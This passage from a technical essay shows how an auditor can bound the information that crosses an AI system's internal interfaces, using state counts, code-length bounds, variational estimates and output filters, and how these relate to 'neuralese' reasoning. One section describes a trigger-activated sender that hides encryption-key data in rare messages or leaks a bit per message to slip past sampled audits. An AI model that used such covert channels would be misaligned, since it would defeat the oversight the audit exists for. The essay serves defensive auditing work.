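If T can take at most M values, its entropy is at most log M, so I(X;T) ≤ log M. A message of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000²⁰ possible values, which gives

20 × log₂ 50,000 = 312 bits

Allowing shorter messages as well adds less than 0.0001 bits. One vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can carry at most 65,536 bits, about as many as 4,200 tokens can.

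This limit needs no samples and holds for every input distribution, even if the developer designed the interface to hide something. The evidence is the code, which shows the number format and whether anything enforces the maximum message length.

The auditor must count everything the receiver reads. If the receiver reads a vector of about 65,500 bits at each of 1,000 positions, the limit is 65.5 million bits. If the sender can also choose among 16 tools when it sends a message, that choice can carry at most 4 more bits. A receiver that can tell in which of 1,000 milliseconds a message arrived may get about 10 more bits from the timing.

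An upper limit based on counting possible states is often far above the amount of information that actually crosses. Lorenzen and colleagues could compute exact values for quantised networks, but only for a known set of inputs. A developer can lower the limit by shortening the messages, rounding the numbers more coarsely or adding noise.

### A tighter limit from a code

Most 20-token sequences are nonsense that a model would almost never write. A language model q that assigns a probability to every possible message can take advantage of this. Standard compression methods can encode a message t in about −log₂ q(t) bits, so likely messages get short codes. For any such model and any discrete T,

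I(X;T) ≤ H(T) ≤ average of −log₂ q(t)

The last term is the cross-entropy. A poor model makes the limit higher than necessary but never too low. To estimate this average from a sample, the auditor needs a maximum code length F. McAllester and Stratos show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average from N messages is then within

F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the true average. For the 20-token message, the procedure is as follows:

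1. Train a model on one set of messages and then fix it. Suppose it needs 60 bits per message on average.
2. Mix it half and half with a uniform distribution over all possible messages. This adds at most 1 bit to any message's code, and no message now costs more than about 313 bits.
3. Encode 10,000 fresh messages with the mixture. The average is at most 61 bits if the fresh messages again average 60 bits under the original model.
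4. Add a margin for sampling error. An upper limit needs only one side of the interval, so ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ). At 95% confidence, the margin is 313 × √(ln 20 / 20,000) = 3.8 bits.

The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most about 65 bits cross per message on average. Because the maximum code length is 313 bits, a kind of message that occurs once in 10,000 inputs can add at most 313/10,000 = 0.03 bits to the average.

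Under McAllester and Stratos's limit, a distribution-free lower bound from 10,000 samples could almost never exceed 34 bits. The limit doesn't apply to upper bounds, because an upper bound needs only one model that predicts the messages well.

Researchers use the same mixing trick to prove how well language models will predict new text. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) calls it prediction smoothing and applies it to each token separately, as does *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026). *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives the best uniform share, which is about C/(1 + C) when the margin is C times the maximum code length. Here C is 0.0122, so the share should be about 1.2% rather than half, which lowers the limit from 64.8 to 63.9 bits. Smoothing each token separately with the same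 share would give a limit of 65.7 bits, because 20 unlikely tokens in a row could then take 440 bits to encode.

If the code lengths don't vary much, an inequality that uses their observed spread gives a smaller margin. With a standard deviation of 20 bits, the margin falls from 3.8 bits to less than 1.

The guarantee requires the test messages to be independent and to come from the distribution the auditor cares about. Ten thousand messages from one long conversation aren't independent. As with a decoder, the auditor must also fix the model before the test. However, McAllester and Stratos give a bound for a model tested on its own training data, after small random changes to its weights. With their example setting, the bound multiplies the measured average by 10/9 and adds a penalty for large weights. An average of 60 bits would become about 67 before the penalty.

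### Why a model does better than counting

If an auditor works from the observed frequencies to avoid choosing a model, the margin depends heavily on the number of possible messages. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Self-Information Rewards* (2022), which needs upper limits on entropy for a different purpose, notes that one standard correction gives a wide interval when there are many possible values, even if the true entropy is very low.

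The table shows the size of this effect when all 10,000 recorded messages are identical. To build the code, the auditor gave 99% of the probability to the repeated message, already seen in an earlier batch, and spread the remaining 1% uniformly.

| Method | Upper limit on H(T) |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the observed frequencies, plus a correction for unseen values | at least 299 bits |
| Limit on the distance between observed and true frequencies | 32 bits |
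| Code fixed before the test | 3.9 bits |

The correction in the first row is log₂(1 + (M − 1)/N), where M is the number of possible messages. It covers only the estimator's average error, so a full confidence limit would be higher. The second row combines two inequalities that Cohen and colleagues describe. They also show that, instead of assuming a maximum number of values, one can make a weaker assumption: a known upper limit on the average of the code length raised to some power above 1. An auditor still has to get that limit from a source other than the sample.

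Coding works less well for large vectors. With a maximum of 65,536 bits, the same formula gives a margin of about 800 bits for 10,000 samples, and reducing the margin to 4 bits would take about 400 million samples. The model also has to predict the last digits of every activation, which may look random even when the network computes them exactly.

For such vectors, the auditor can encode the inputs instead, because I(X;T) never exceeds H(X). If a language model can encode the prompts in 300 bits on average, a hidden state computed from them carries at most 300 bits plus a margin, regardless of the vector's size. The method requires a maximum prompt length. It can't show that the layer removes any information, because the limit would be the same if the whole prompt crossed.

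### Subtracting the sender's random choices

H(T) includes every source of variation in the message. If a language model picks its words at random from its own probabilities, some of that variation has nothing to do with the input. An auditor who knows those probabilities, p(t|x), can subtract it with the upper bound for interfaces whose noise is known, called the variational upper bound. For messages, it reads:

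I(X;T) ≤ average of [log₂ p(t|x) − log₂ q(t)]

Poole and colleagues show that this limit exceeds the true value by exactly D(p(t)‖q(t)), the divergence between the real distribution of messages and the auditor's model of it, so a better model gives a tighter limit.

Suppose the sender's random choices account for 25 of the 61 bits, so −log₂ p(t|x) averages 25. Subtracting them leaves an average of 36 bits. The difference for a single message can't exceed 313 bits, but it can be very negative when the sender happens to pick an unlikely message. The auditor can replace every value below −7 with −7, which can only raise the average. The values then span 320 bits and the margin is 3.9 bits. If the replacement hardly changes the average, the limit is about 40 bits instead of 65.

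The probabilities must be the ones the sender samples from, after any temperature setting or cut-off for unlikely words. A sender that always picks the most likely word makes no random choices, so there is nothing to subtract.

The lower figure also holds only if the receiver doesn't know the random numbers the sender uses to choose its words. If the sender draws its words with a pseudorandom generator and the receiver knows the seed, the receiver can work out which message each possible input would have produced. The 25 bits can then carry information about the input, so only the 65-bit limit is guaranteed. An auditor claiming the lower figure has to check who generates the random numbers.

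Another version needs no separate model of the messages. The auditor runs K inputs, collects one message from each, and divides the probability of each message under its own input by its average probability under the other K − 1 inputs. The average log of this ratio is an upper bound on I(X;T). Including the message's own input in the denominator's average gives a form of InfoNCE, which is a lower bound. Poole and colleagues point out that the true value lies between the two.

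The range between the two bounds can be wide. Suppose K is 1,000, and each message has a probability of 2⁻²⁵ under its own input and 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under every other input. The lower bound is then at its ceiling of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while the upper bound is 75 bits. Both bounds hold for averages over many batches but may not hold for a single batch. Poole and colleagues found that the upper bound had large bias and variance when batches were too small.

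### Limiting the undeclared part

The same approach limits what crosses beyond the declared content C. The auditor uses a model q(t|c) that sees the declared content before it encodes the message:

I(X;T|C) ≤ H(T|C) ≤ average of −log₂ q(t|c)

Suppose the 20-token message reports a diagnosis, and giving the model that diagnosis reduces the average code length from 60 to 40 bits. With the same mixing and test, at most 45 undeclared bits cross per message. If the sender's random choices again account for 25 bits, the auditor can subtract them, which lowers the limit to about 20 bits.

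The 65-bit total is the sum of the declared part, I(C;T), and the undeclared part. A decoder that recovers C from the messages gives a lower bound on I(C;T), which the auditor can subtract from the total to limit the undeclared part. Subtracting the entropy of C would be a mistake without proof that the messages carry C, because a sender that left out the diagnosis could use all 65 bits for something else.

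Much of what remains in H(T|C) may be harmless variation in wording. The limit counts "no sign of fracture" and "no fracture seen" as different messages, whether the sender picked between them for style or to signal the patient's sex. A developer can remove this choice of wording by having a trusted program write the message from the declared concepts with a fixed template. H(T|C) is then zero, and the auditor can confirm this by reading the code, without any samples.

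A high limit doesn't show that anything leaks. If another auditor has a better language model that needs only 30 bits given the diagnosis, the limit falls from 45 to 35 bits, and both limits are valid for the same interface. To show that the gap between a limit and the declared content contains a real leak, someone has to decode the leaked information.

### What an average can hide

A limit of 65 bits on average allows some messages to carry far more. Suppose a sender behaves normally unless the input contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one input in a million. When the phrase appears, the sender fills all 20 tokens with data from the input. Such a message can carry up to 312 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. These messages add only about 0.0003 bits to the average, and a test on 10,000 random inputs would miss the phrase 99% of the time.

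The 65-bit limit is still correct for the inputs that the auditor sampled, but it doesn't cover the case where someone who knows the phrase puts it in every input. The limit from counting states also covers that case, because it doesn't depend on the inputs.

Samples can show that unusual messages are rare. If the auditor decides in advance to look for messages with codes longer than 200 bits and finds none in 10,000, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of messages have codes that long, which still allows 300 in a million.

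*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) describes a related method for bounding the probability of any single message that hasn't appeared in the sample, however many messages are possible. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.1%. This rules out a common secret signal, but a sender that transmits different data each time rarely repeats a message, so the total probability of all unseen messages may be much higher.

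A developer can use a code to set a limit that holds for every input by blocking messages whose code length is too high. Suppose a filter computes each message's code length under a fixed model and replaces any message over 100 bits with the same error notice. A message passes only if its probability under the model is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Since the probabilities add up to 1, at most 2¹⁰⁰ messages can pass. The receiver sees one of those or the notice, so no choice of inputs can make the interface carry more than about 100 bits per message. The filter also blocks some legitimate messages, because 60 bits is only the average length.

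All of these limits apply to a single message. A thousand messages with a limit of 65 bits each could carry 65,000 bits, and a sender that leaks one bit per message needs only 256 messages to pass on the encryption key.

### Published figures

As of October 2026, no AI developer or research institute appears to have published a measured bit count, or a proven limit tighter than a state count, for an internal interface of a deployed model. The closest figures come from the debate about "neuralese", a model's reasoning in vectors instead of words. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, which compares a token with the vectors that pass between a model's layers. A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 holds roughly as much information as one sixteen-bit number, while the vectors contain thousands of such numbers. *an idea for avoiding neuralese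 architectures* puts the token at 16.6 bits.

By that count, a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers could hold about 3,900 times as much information as a token. But this ratio compares capacities, and the vector may use very little of its capacity. Even when Kuratov and colleagues optimised a vector in a small Llama model to store as much text as possible, it used about 6% of its capacity.

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares written reasoning with reasoning in vectors in a similar way, but assumes that each number in a vector holds only a limited number of reliable bits. This gives a smaller upper limit than counting every bit in the number format. The limit applies to vectors rounded to that precision, so it covers a real model only if the next step reads the rounded values.

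Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures a different property, the length of the chain of computation that a model can do without putting intermediate results into natural language. An output counts as natural language only if its tokens get their meanings from the model's original training on text. This requirement excludes reasoning in vectors, but it doesn't limit how many bits the output can carry. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model writing 20 ordinary tokens can still choose among 50,000²⁰ sequences.
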